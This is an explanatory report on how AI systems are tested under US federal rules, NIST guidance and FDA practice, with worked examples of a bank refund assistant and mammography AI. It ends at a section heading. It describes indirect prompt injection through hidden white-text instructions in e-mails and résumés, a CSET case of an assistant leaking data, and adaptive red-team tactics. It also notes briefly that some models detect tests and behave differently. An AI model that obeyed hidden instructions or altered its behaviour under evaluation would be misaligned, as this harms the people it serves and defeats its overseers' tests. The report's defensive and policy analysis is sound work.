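# Which tests an AI system needs for its use, with red-teaming for security as the example

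## Kinds of tests and the six questions a testing rule must answer

Testing an AI system means using a specified method to find out how it behaves, before or while people rely on it. Laws, regulators' guidance and purchasing contracts increasingly require testing, including for medical devices, cars, hiring software and banking systems. These requirements differ a great deal, but a system that meets any of them can be called "tested".

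Suppose a bank uses an AI assistant, which we'll call the refund assistant, to answer customer e-mail. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to generate more text. The assistant reads each incoming message, looks up the customer's account, and writes and sends a reply. It can refund a disputed fee of up to 50 euros without an employee's approval, and it passes larger refunds to an employee.

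A bank can truthfully say that its AI assistant has been tested even if the assistant serves some customers badly and can be tricked by attackers. Suppose the supplier ran it on a thousand standard customer-service questions and it got 95% right. Suppose also that customers writing in their second language get wrong answers twice as often as everyone else, but nobody noticed because the supplier reported only the average. The same assistant might refund 50 euros to anyone who sends it an e-mail with an instruction to do so in white text on a white background. Security researchers call this trick indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads to make it act for the attacker.

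The white-text e-mail example is plausible. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes a similar case from a real exercise, in which a company assistant that can read and send e-mail follows hidden instructions to pass private company data to attackers.

### Evaluation, testing, verification and validation

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes four terms that people tend to use interchangeably. Evaluation, the umbrella term, means using a documented method to find out whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria. Verification is an evaluation against the specification. If the refund assistant's specification sets a ceiling of 50 euros, verification would check whether it can ever pay out 51. Validation is an evaluation against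 the intended use, so the bank would check whether the assistant settles fee disputes the way this bank needs for its own customers.

NIST uses "testing" to mean one kind of evaluation, which measures a specified characteristic by a repeatable procedure. Scoring a system on a fixed dataset is a test, and so is sending it many queries at once to see how it performs under heavy load. A survey of user satisfaction is an evaluation but not a test.

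The distinction between verification and validation matters most in practice, because nobody can validate a system without knowing its use case, the particular job it does for particular people. A developer who sells the same model to a bank, a hospital and a games studio can check it against a specification but cannot validate it for all three. The bank knows its customers but has little insight into the model. NIST's outline describes this split in knowledge as one reason AI systems are hard to evaluate.

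Read strictly, NIST's definition of testing would exclude much of red-teaming, because attackers who improvise don't follow a repeatable procedure. Hardly anyone uses the word that strictly, so from here on "test" has its wider everyday meaning. The vocabulary is also unsettled. NIST was still asking for comments on how to define the four words when it published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for building customised assessments.

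### What each method can find

The cheapest test to start with is a benchmark, a fixed set of inputs with a fixed way of scoring the outputs. The bank can use one to compare two suppliers' models on the same thousand questions in an afternoon. However, the questions are not adapted to the system being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that scores cluster near the top and no longer distinguish between models, and that some models detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

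To validate the assistant on local data, the bank takes e-mails that its customers sent last year, has experienced staff mark the right response to each, and compares the assistant's responses with theirs. This catches a model that does well on generic questions but gets this bank's overdraft fees wrong. It won't catch problems with anything that last year's customers didn't write about, and the archive contains no attacks on the assistant, which did not exist last year.

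Comparing results across groups of people is a separate step that is easy to skip. When the bank compares the error rate for second-language writers with the rate for everyone else, it finds a gap that the average hid. The comparison doesn't show what causes the gap, and it works only for groups the bank can identify. Even if the rates are equal, both may be too high.

For a simulation, the bank builds an artificial inbox with invented customers and dummy accounts and runs the assistant in it. Staff can test how the assistant handles events too rare or too expensive to wait for, such as ten thousand fee disputes on the morning after a billing error. The weakness is that invented customers only do what their designers thought of.

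A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a defined computer system. NIST's glossary defines *penetration testing* as testing in which assessors try to get past a system's security features, usually under specific constraints. At the bank, they might probe the mail server, the staff login and the connection to the payments system. They could find all of these secure and still miss the white-text e-mail, because it involves no break-in. The e-mail arrives as an ordinary message through the usual channel, and the assistant uses a power that the bank gave it.

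In red-teaming, people or programs act as attackers and adapt their attempts to the system. If white text fails, they might try a forged note from the complaints department, then the same note in Portuguese, then a request spread over three e-mails. Bengio and colleagues consider this adaptation a key advantage over benchmarks. But people looking for the worst case learn little about how often ordinary customers get bad answers. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) also points out that red-teaming can prove that a system has a weakness but can't prove that it has none.

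In a field trial, the assistant replies to real customers in the real setting, where possible alongside a comparison group whose e-mail still goes to employees. The bank learns whether people understand the replies or ring the call centre anyway. A trial of a few weeks with a few hundred customers will seldom reveal rare failures, and attackers may not target it. Monitoring in use means that staff and software track refunds, complaints and odd patterns for as long as the assistant runs. Monitoring catches problems that no test before launch could, such as a scam invented since then. But by the time anyone notices a failure, it has often already harmed the bank or a customer.

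A pilot that NIST (2025) ran under the name ARIA showed how much the choice of method can change the verdict. NIST tested AI applications at three levels: a short list of pre-written prompts, red-teaming by people trying to break the application's rules, and "field testing" by people using it as an ordinary user might. The field testers worked from instruction sheets, so this was milder than a field trial with a bank's real customers. NIST published example scores for three applications, with a maximum of 10 and higher scores meaning more risk.

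| Level of testing | Travel planner | TV guide that must avoid spoilers | Meal planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-written prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

Only scores in the same column are comparable, because each column is a different application doing a different task. A different method gave the worst score in each column. For the travel planner, pre-written prompts alone produced a quarter of the risk score that red-teaming did. For the meal planner, the pre-written prompts produced a worse score than red-teaming. There were eight of them, about hamburgers and hot dogs, including one for a cook with a nut allergy and one for a coeliac patient.

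The individual figures deserve little weight. The prompt lists had between three and eight entries, and the scores for red-teaming and field testing combine expert annotators' judgements with the testers' own impressions, while the scores for pre-written prompts use only the annotators' judgements. The TV guide's bad field score depends on the testers' impressions. But the methods still disagree when only the annotators' judgements are counted. Pre-written prompts make the travel planner look much safer than red-teaming does (0.72 against 3.52) and the meal planner much worse (6.30 against 3.74).

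### What people mean by red-teaming

Red-teaming is the most confusing of these terms, and its history explains part of the confusion. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to a Prussian army war game of 1812 in which red pieces stood for the enemy. American Cold War simulations used red for the Soviet Union, and security specialists later adopted the term for attacks on computer networks. In security it has a fairly firm meaning. NIST's glossary describes a *red team exercise* as a simulated attack on an organisation's mission or business processes under realistic conditions. Such a red team might ignore the refund assistant, phone a bank employee, pretend to be the IT department and work its way to the payments system from there.

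AI developers borrowed the term "red-teaming" and mostly used it for testing the model. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to test eight language models, chiefly by typing prompts. The challenges included getting a model to give a confidently wrong answer to a maths problem and getting it to reveal a fake credit card number. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from October 2023, reports that some experts consider this closer to stress testing than to red-teaming as security people know it. This kind of testing also focuses more on safety, meaning less harm from misuse or malfunction, than on security, meaning defence against malicious actors.

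Others use "red-teaming" more broadly still. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) says the aim is to view a system's entire "harm surface", so a rude reply or false legal advice would count as a finding. In the interviews behind *Organization Matters* (2025), one practitioner described the work as simulating hackers and another compared it to content moderation. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that there is no sharp line between automated red-teaming and safety benchmarking. A program that sends every system the same ten thousand stored attack prompts, without adapting them to the system, is a benchmark even if its supplier calls it red-teaming.

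Majumdar and colleagues prefer an older, broader idea of red-teaming as a critical exercise that covers a system's whole life and begins by asking whether the job needs AI at all. A bank could reasonably do this, but if it were a legal duty, compliance would be very hard to check. A shared definition may eventually come from the international standards bodies. Their specification on red-teaming, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, includes terminology in its scope and was at an early stage in April 2025.

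From here on, red-teaming means the adaptive kind, in which people or programs act as attackers and adjust to what they find. The main concern is security, where the attacker wants money, data or control that the system's owner does not mean to give away. The target is the whole system, which for the refund assistant includes the model, the inbox, the access to accounts and the refund function. According to NIST's outline, examining only the model's security would leave out the infrastructure around it, so the findings would not reflect the security of the system.

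A red team also needs a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want, and what they can see and change. For the refund assistant, it might describe an outsider who wants refunds or another customer's details, and who can e-mail the bank and read the replies but cannot see the assistant's instructions. In CSET's example of a bank vault, a bank worried about burglars gives its red team lockpicks and rope, while a bank worried about smooth talkers gives it personnel files. If the equipment doesn't match the worry, the bank may get a false sense of security.

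### The six questions

In 2023 CSET warned regulators that a testing requirement without a common definition of red-teaming would be wide open to interpretation. The method is only one of the places where a rule can be open. These six questions cover the main ones:

1. What triggers the duty to test?
2. Which method does the rule name?
3. How much testing is due?
4. Who tests?
5. What counts as passing?
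6. Who checks?

Suppose a rule requires banks to red-team any AI system that handles customers' money before putting it into use. Because the rule doesn't define red-teaming, a bank's developers could comply in an afternoon by running two hundred stored attack prompts against the model alone, with no inbox or refund function attached. Bengio and colleagues report that the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and access to tools can all change the outcome significantly. An afternoon of testing by the developers is therefore very different from a month of testing by outsiders, but either would satisfy the rule.

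Twelve of the two hundred prompts succeed. The developers record this and launch the system, because the rule sets no pass mark, the result a system must reach before anyone may use it. No one outside the bank will read the write-up. Half a year later, the bank replaces the model and raises the refund ceiling to 500 euros. The rule doesn't require a new test, because the system is already in use. The bank has followed the rule throughout without making its customers' money any safer.

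A single gap can make the rule ineffective. If the rule sets a strict pass mark but no minimum amount of testing, the bank can try five attacks, see all five fail and report a success rate of zero for the attackers. If the rule also requires at least a thousand attempts but lets the bank choose the tester, the bank can hire whoever promises the weakest attacks.

A rule can answer a question while leaving room for choice. NIST's planned standard deliberately leaves the choice of methods open because NIST considers them to be changing too fast, and a law could do the same. "The operator chooses the method" counts as an answer if the operator must record the choice, give reasons, and show both to someone who can reject them. A rule can also answer all six questions and still require an unsuitable test. For the refund assistant, a law could require an outside auditor to compare error rates across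 customer groups every year, using a fixed sample and a published threshold, and a regulator to read the result. That law would answer all six questions, but the assistant would still pay refunds to anyone who sent it instructions hidden in white text.

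## US federal agencies must test but choose the method

The US government has a testing rule for its own use of AI, but each agency chooses the test. The rule comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, usually called M-25-21, dates from 3 April 2025 and replaced a Biden administration memorandum. Its main purpose is to get agencies to use more AI. Testing before deployment is one of seven "minimum risk management practices" it requires for the most consequential uses, and OMB's instructions for that testing are two sentences long.

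### Which uses fall under the rule

Agencies must follow these practices only for "high-impact" AI. OMB defines this as AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy, health and safety, critical infrastructure, and access to jobs, credit, housing and government services.

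OMB also lists fifteen categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. Some involve physical danger, such as moving robots and vehicles or handling hazardous chemicals. Many involve decisions about people, such as diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing asylum seekers, deciding on loans and benefits, detecting fraud against government services, and screening job applicants. Translation is also on the list if the response is legally binding.

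To rebut the presumption, an agency official must explain in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a particular use doesn't meet the definition, and the agency must publish a summary. The chief AI officer can reverse the decision at any time and must give it to OMB on request.

Whether a use is high-impact depends largely on the words "principal basis", which OMB does not define further. OMB states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so having a person make the final decision doesn't automatically exclude it. But OMB adds in a footnote that a tool in one of the listed categories may fall outside the definition if its output isn't a principal basis for what the agency does. An agency whose staff read an AI-written summary before they decide could find support for classifying the use either way.

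### Two sentences on testing

Suppose an agency buys a program that scores job applications, and accepts that this use is high-impact. It must then develop a test and a risk-reduction plan that "reflect expected real-world outcomes". If it can't see the program's code, model or data, which is common with bought software, it must use an alternative test. OMB gives two examples, which here would mean sending applications to the program and looking at the scores, or giving the vendor test applications and receiving the results.

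Giving the vendor the test applications is risky, because the vendor can then tune the program to them. In its purchasing advice, OMB encourages agencies to make sure that vendors don't train their systems on the test data, but it doesn't make this a condition of the alternative test.

OMB names no test method for job screening or for any of the other fourteen categories. The memorandum doesn't mention benchmarks, penetration tests or red-teaming. OMB comes closest when it encourages agencies to test purchased AI in real-world conditions and recommends usability testing as one way to consult the public. OMB also lists "adversarial evasion or manipulation" among the sources of risk, which should alert the agency that applicants might try to trick the program, perhaps by adding keywords to a résumé in white text. But OMB doesn't instruct the agency to test whether such tricks work. The agency's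 lack of access to the model would not be a good reason to skip that test, since applicants don't have access either.

The agency could run two hundred old applications through the program and check that the scores look sensible. It could also compare the scores of equally qualified men and women, run the program alongside a human panel for three months, or pay people to try to cheat it. Any of these tests could satisfy the two sentences.

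Agencies also decide how much to test. OMB wants risk management to be proportionate to the anticipated risk but sets no minimum amount of testing and no pass mark. An agency must have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that isn't performing "at an appropriate level", and the agency decides what level is appropriate.

The main check inside the agency is an independent review of the impact assessment, which is required for every high-impact use. The assessment covers the use's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on people's rights. An employee who had no part in developing the system must review it, and the comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk. OMB gives the reviewer no power to stop the launch. The reviewer may not learn the test results, because the assessment must include a summary of the data used in testing but need not include the results.

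OMB is firmer about what agencies do after launch. They must keep testing and reviewing high-impact uses where feasible, and their monitoring must be able to detect changes to the system or how people use it. Agencies must also state in the impact assessment when they will reassess the system after a significant modification, so an agency that replaces the model can't rely only on earlier tests.

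### Pilots, waivers and the order to stop

A pilot is exempt from all seven practices if it is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies it, and the people it affects can opt in or out where possible. The agency must still apply the practices "where practicable". Some exemption makes sense, because an agency can't run a field trial if it has to finish all its testing first. However, OMB doesn't say how many people or months would make a pilot too large or too long.

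A waiver lets an agency skip one or more of the practices for a particular system. The chief AI officer must find in writing that meeting the requirement would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, must renew it every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary.

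Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the practices in place for every high-impact use. They had to "safely discontinue" any use that did not comply. This is the strongest part of the rule, but the government enforces it almost entirely by checking itself. OMB can get the documentation through periodic reviews, through the yearly inventories in which agencies list their AI uses, or by asking for it. The memorandum gives the public no rights, so a rejected job applicant can't use it to demand a test. It also doesn't cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the practices.

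### What agencies did at the deadline

After the deadline passed, the trade news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes very different responses.

| Agency | High-impact uses | Position after 3 April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed | Filled in nine compliance fields for these uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
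| Labor | 1, a tool that removes personal information | Reported that it had put all the practices in place |
| NASA | 1 | Reported proper guardrails, but its inventory listed monitoring as unfinished and the independent review as not completed |
| State | 2, after retiring a third | Met some requirements; gave no information on appeals for either use |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 1 deployed | Had not met all requirements; reclassified a records management system as not high-impact |
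| Energy | 2 deployed, until it reclassified both | No longer had to apply the practices to them |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | No updated inventory | Did not respond to FedScoop |

The order to stop had some effect. Veterans Affairs took four uses out of service, and Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short. The 90 completed entries at Veterans Affairs are harder to interpret, because under the memorandum the department could truthfully report pre-deployment testing after either a quick check or a proper clinical trial. The difference matters a great deal for some of the tools, such as those that help to review the results of colonoscopies and breast exams.

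Energy may have reclassified the two uses to correct a mistaken label rather than to evade the requirements. The uses were Microsoft's Copilot office assistant and Copilot Studio, a tool for building assistants, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An assistant that drafts documents for laboratory staff probably isn't a principal basis for decisions about anybody's rights or safety.

Homeland Security is the more worrying case. Its officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and confirm their identity by matching the photo to a database. FedScoop calls the app one of the department's most controversial high-impact uses. The department had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but agencies had known the deadline for a year. They had also been working on similar requirements since March 2024, as Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology,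 a civil liberties group, pointed out.

The Department of Energy also seemed confused about when it needed a waiver. It had one of the few in use, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The waiver excused the tool from independent review, but the department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it didn't need the review.

### Is a recommendation a principal basis?

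Since April, the argument has been more about which uses need testing than about how to test them. On 27 August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the federal government, told agencies that several common uses of AI in hiring, including evaluating applicants and reviewing files before a job offer, are generally not high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) explains that agencies don't have to test uses outside the high-impact category before deployment.

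OPM acknowledges that hiring decisions are on OMB's list. But it argues that if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the AI's work, the official's review justifies the decision, and the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for it. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that agencies had too often assumed that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact.

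Anex-Ries told FedScoop that the guidance was generally a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions. He was most worried about its treatment of applicant evaluations. A tool could assess a candidate, write a summary and make a recommendation and still be exempt, even though all of these would probably have a big influence on who gets the job. He noted that a number of agencies had used similar logic in their latest inventories.

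OPM's reading fits OMB's footnote, but it depends on how officials behave. An official with 400 applications and a ranked list may look carefully at the top 20 and never open the rest, in which case the program has in effect rejected 380 people. An agency could check whether its officials review candidates independently by planting some wrong recommendations and counting how many the officials catch, or by comparing their choices with those of colleagues who never saw the scores. But OPM's reading generally excuses the agency from running such tests.

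A similar dispute came up at the Small Business Administration (SBA). In April it was among the agencies that had identified no high-impact uses, and in September its inspector general reported that it had no process for identifying them. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) describes the case the inspector general singled out, a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic assistance loans. The pilot was missing from the agency's inventory. The inspector general believed it was high-impact, but SBA managers said it wasn't, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent.

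The inspector general seems to have the stronger case under the memorandum, since fraud detection and loans are both on the list. The managers could reply that a flag only starts an investigation and that people decide what happens next, so the dispute would again depend on what "principal basis" means. The model might have been exempt anyway as a pilot, provided that the chief AI officer had certified it. The SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a better way to identify high-impact uses.

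### NIST offers ways to choose a test

Most of NIST's recent work on testing is about how to choose a method, rather than which test an agency should run. At the end of July 2026, NIST's planned standard on AI testing was still only an outline, and the outline leaves the choice of methods open. NIST plans to list common methods in an appendix and expects the list to be incomplete.

Under the main text, organisations would start from their objectives, turn these into requirements they can assess, and then look for a method that fits their budget and technical limits. The guidance on documentation may be the most useful part for a reviewer. NIST wants evaluators to explain what they could and could not measure, how certain the results are and why they made their choices. If an agency followed this advice, its independent reviewer would at least see the reasons for the test. But the standard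 would be voluntary, and NIST intends to hand the draft to a private-sector committee and have no special say in the result.

In its draft framework of August 2026, NIST describes a TEVV-Athlon as a set of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts an organisation wants to measure. TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft includes a worked example and practical guidance. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the framework's four stages: articulate and organise, define and construct, apply and measure, synthesise and interrogate.

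For the job-screening program, the agency might first write down its goal, which is to fill posts faster without losing good candidates. In the second stage it would decide how to measure "losing good candidates", perhaps as the share of people hired in the past two years whom the program would have rejected, and build the test. It would then run the test and, in the last stage, ask what the result supports. The agency only knows how well people performed if it hired them, so the test can't reveal good candidates whom both the old process and the new program would reject.

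This is a sensible way to design a test, but its usefulness depends on the objectives. If the agency's only written objective had been to fill posts faster, it could have completed all four stages without comparing groups of applicants or trying a doctored résumé.

NIST does give method-specific advice in one area, automated benchmarks. Its draft NIST AI 800-2 sets out preliminary practices, intended for voluntary adoption, for running these benchmarks on language models and AI agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented the draft for comment until 31 March 2026. The draft could help an agency run a benchmark properly, but the agency would still need to decide whether a benchmark is the right test for its use.

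### Penetration tests and red-team exercises in NIST's security controls

NIST is much more specific about security. It maintains a catalogue of security controls (safeguards and checks), SP 800-53, and selects a baseline set of them for each of three levels of system impact, low, moderate and high. Impact here means the damage if the system's information leaked, was changed without permission or became unavailable. OMB means something different by "high-impact" AI, so the job-screening program could be high-impact under OMB's memorandum and still run on a system that needs only the moderate baseline.

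The moderate baseline includes neither penetration testing nor red-team exercises. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* assigns penetration testing, and the use of an independent team to do it, only to the high baseline. Red-team exercises are in NIST's control catalogue but in none of the three baselines. An agency can add them if its risk assessment calls for them.

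NIST is now adapting the catalogue to AI through overlays, which are selections of controls for a particular kind of system. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS in October 2026 because an executive order had told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists planned overlays for assistants based on language models, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

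The overlay for predictive AI is the furthest along. One of the two example uses in the outline that NIST (2026) issued for a workshop in January is a program that scans résumés, predicts which candidates will succeed and automates the first round of screening. NIST assumes that the organisation already has the moderate baseline in place, which includes neither penetration testing nor red-team exercises. It proposes adding penetration testing both as a control for the organisation that uses the system and as a task for the developer, who would also carry out threat modelling and look for vulnerabilities. It does not propose adding red-team exercises, but it describes the list as incomplete and has asked for comments on using the moderate baseline as a starting point.

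For the résumé program, the overlay would therefore improve on OMB's two sentences, because it names a test. But that test might not catch the white-text trick, since penetration testers might never submit a dishonest résumé. NIST also proposes controls on incoming data, and advises organisations to check it for system-level commands. This could stop an applicant from inserting computer code, but not necessarily from adding "award-winning project manager" forty times in white, since those are ordinary words.

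In the outline, NIST also suggests that developers set quality metrics, which can include resilience against known types of attack. NIST says that organisations are not expected to deploy models that fall short, which makes the metrics close to a pass mark, although the organisation chooses the numbers.

Cloud services are a partial exception. FedRAMP, the programme that clears them for federal use, has its own moderate baseline, and The Art of Service's *FedRAMP Moderate CA-8(2)* shows that it includes red-team exercises. The organisation defines the exercises itself, so a vendor could host the résumé program in a cloud service that has gone through a serious red-team exercise that might have had nothing to do with résumés.

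Hidden instructions are a bigger threat to assistants and agents, which act on what they read, than to a program that only produces a score. The overlays for assistants and agents are at an earlier stage. In January NIST planned to release drafts during 2026 and 2027 and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. In October the January outline was still the latest text on the project page.

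### Should OMB name the methods?

Supporters of flexibility argue that testing methods change too quickly to write into a rule. In *2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025), the AI company Hugging Face commended NIST for avoiding prescriptive methods in a rapidly evolving field, but also asked for more concrete guidance. It wanted case studies and examples of methods, including ways to detect contamination (when a model has already seen the test questions during training).

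Marks, a consultant who has spent much of his career on technology risk assessments, likes flexibility for a different reason. In his experience, organisations become very good at proving that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. A fixed list of tests would make this worse, because suppliers would optimise for those tests. He would rather ask what the evaluators were trying to learn, why they chose their measurements, what assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what they didn't test.

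The federal record gives little reason to think that leaving the method open prevents box-ticking. OMB prescribed no method, and agencies still filled in compliance fields, nine for each use at Veterans Affairs. An agency can complete such a field after almost any test, so a reader can't tell from two completed entries whether one agency did far more work than the other.

The argument for naming methods is that agencies otherwise can't know when they have tested enough. A careful agency may spend months on a harmless tool. OPM's guidance shows that the government is willing to be specific when it thinks uncertainty is holding agencies back. The guidance identifies which uses of AI in hiring generally fall outside the high-impact category. It could also specify which tests a high-impact hiring tool should go through.

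Rapid change is also a weaker argument for some uses than for others. NIST itself says that supervised machine learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, is relatively mature and has well-established test methods. Many tools for matching faces, flagging fraud or reading medical scans work this way. OMB could require an agency using an app like Mobile Fortify to measure how often the app matches a photograph to the wrong person, and to report the rate separately for different groups. That requirement would not need to change every time a vendor releases a new model.

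For an assistant that reads e-mail from strangers, OMB could require red-teaming and let the red team choose the attack techniques. The rule should not specify them, because attackers would soon move on to techniques it doesn't cover.

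## Medical devices are tested for clinical accuracy and for security

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices in the United States. It is more specific about testing than OMB, and its staff usually see the evidence before a device goes on sale. Suppose a company has built an AI tool that reads mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and scores each one for how likely it is to show cancer. The company needs one set of tests to convince FDA that the tool is good at spotting cancer, and an entirely different set to show that it is reasonably secure against attackers.

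FDA has finalized its guidance on device security, but its main guidance on AI is still a draft. The draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), is marked "Not for Implementation". It recommends what companies should submit about the AI in a device, and includes advice on usability evaluation and an example of a model card, a short standard description of a model. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Even final guidance consists mostly of recommendations, and a company can take another approach if it satisfies the law.

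### Sensitivity and specificity

Two numbers together describe how well the tool spots cancer. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it does not flag. Neither is much use alone, since a tool that flagged every woman would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. The company can usually raise one number, while lowering the other, by changing the score at which the tool flags a mammogram.

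Here is an invented test on 10,000 women, split by breast density. Dense tissue looks white on a mammogram, as tumours do, so it can hide them.

| Women | With cancer | Flagged | Sensitivity | Without cancer | Not flagged | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less dense breasts | 60 | 54 | 90% | 5,940 | 5,821 | 98% |
| Dense breasts | 40 | 26 | 65% | 3,960 | 3,881 | 98% |
| All | 100 | 80 | 80% | 9,900 | 9,702 | 98% |

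The tool misses 20 cancers. It also raises 198 false alarms, so fewer than a third of the women it flags have cancer, which is normal in screening because so few of the women have the disease. The 65% sensitivity for women with dense breasts is more worrying, and nobody would see it if the company reported only the bottom row. It is also a rough estimate, because only 40 of the 10,000 women tested had both dense breasts and cancer. That is a small number for comparing groups, and the true sensitivity for this group could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 78%.

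The test images should come from hospitals that supplied none of the training images. A model can learn quirks of one hospital's scanners or patients, and testing it on more images from that hospital won't reveal the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was already in clinical use when researchers tested it on outside data. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

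Someone also has to establish which women had cancer. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* describes a test of a commercial AI system on 257,671 stored Danish mammograms. The researchers counted a woman as having cancer if a tissue examination confirmed it, and as cancer-free if no cancer appeared within 24 months. By that standard, the first radiologist to read each mammogram caught 63.7% of the cancers, and two radiologists together caught 73.9%. A tool with a sensitivity of 80% would therefore compare well with the radiologists.

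A reader study is closer to practice, because radiologists read the stored images with and without the tool. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites one in which sensitivity rose from 83% to 86% with AI and specificity rose from 77% to 79%. But radiologists may read differently in a study than on a working day. The recommendations also summarise a review of 16 studies, in which AI outperformed radiologists in reader studies but only matched the decisions radiologists had made in real screening. A company that relied on reader studies might therefore overstate its tool's advantage.

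### A randomised trial of 106,000 women

Researchers in Sweden put AI into a working screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet*, gives the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups, and later excluded 19 from the analysis. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden.

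In the other group, software called Transpara read the mammogram first. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sent low-risk and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and that it also helped the radiologists make decisions. The article describes Transpara as FDA-approved, so it is a real counterpart of the invented tool.

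The researchers mainly wanted to know about interval cancers, cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. If the software had wrongly reassured a radiologist working alone, some women would later have been diagnosed with interval cancers. The detection rates below come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which Sánchez summarises.

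| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Gommers and colleagues would accept AI-supported screening as no worse than standard screening if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in the interval cancer rate. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so AI-supported screening met this criterion. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

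The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, and it came mostly from radiologists finding more cancers at screening (1.4 more per 1,000 women) rather than from fewer interval cancers (0.2 fewer). Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round, and finding them early may well have helped those women. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm. The trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so it can't show how much the women benefited.

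Diagnostic Imaging (2026), a trade publication, reports that sensitivity among women with extremely dense breasts was 71.1% with AI and 60% without it. Sensitivity also improved across age groups and for invasive cancers, but not for in-situ cancers, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue.

Radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do, and testing the software on stored images could not have shown whether that was safe. The researchers had to let one radiologist work alone on most mammograms and then wait to see which women developed cancer. With stored images, doctors have already made their decisions, so if the tool flags a small tumour that everyone missed, nobody can call the woman back for a biopsy. If her cancer appeared 30 months later, the Danish test would have counted the tool's correct warning as a false alarm.

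Testing the software alone also leaves out how doctors respond to it. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of written diagnostic cases in which the language model GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. Doctors with access to it scored 76%, only slightly more than the 74% scored by doctors without it. In other experiments, people reading scans became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong.

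Requiring a trial like the Swedish one for every device would be hard. Almost five years passed between the first woman's enrolment and the final results, and a company may replace its model several times in that period. The results also depend on how radiologists work. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares the Swedish trial with a study in Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. Software support raised detection there from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000, a smaller gain than in Sweden. The review averages the results of three such studies but advises against using the average, because the studies addressed different questions. An American clinic where one radiologist reads each mammogram would learn more from the Korean study, since it has no second reader whose work the software could save.

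### Four kinds of security test

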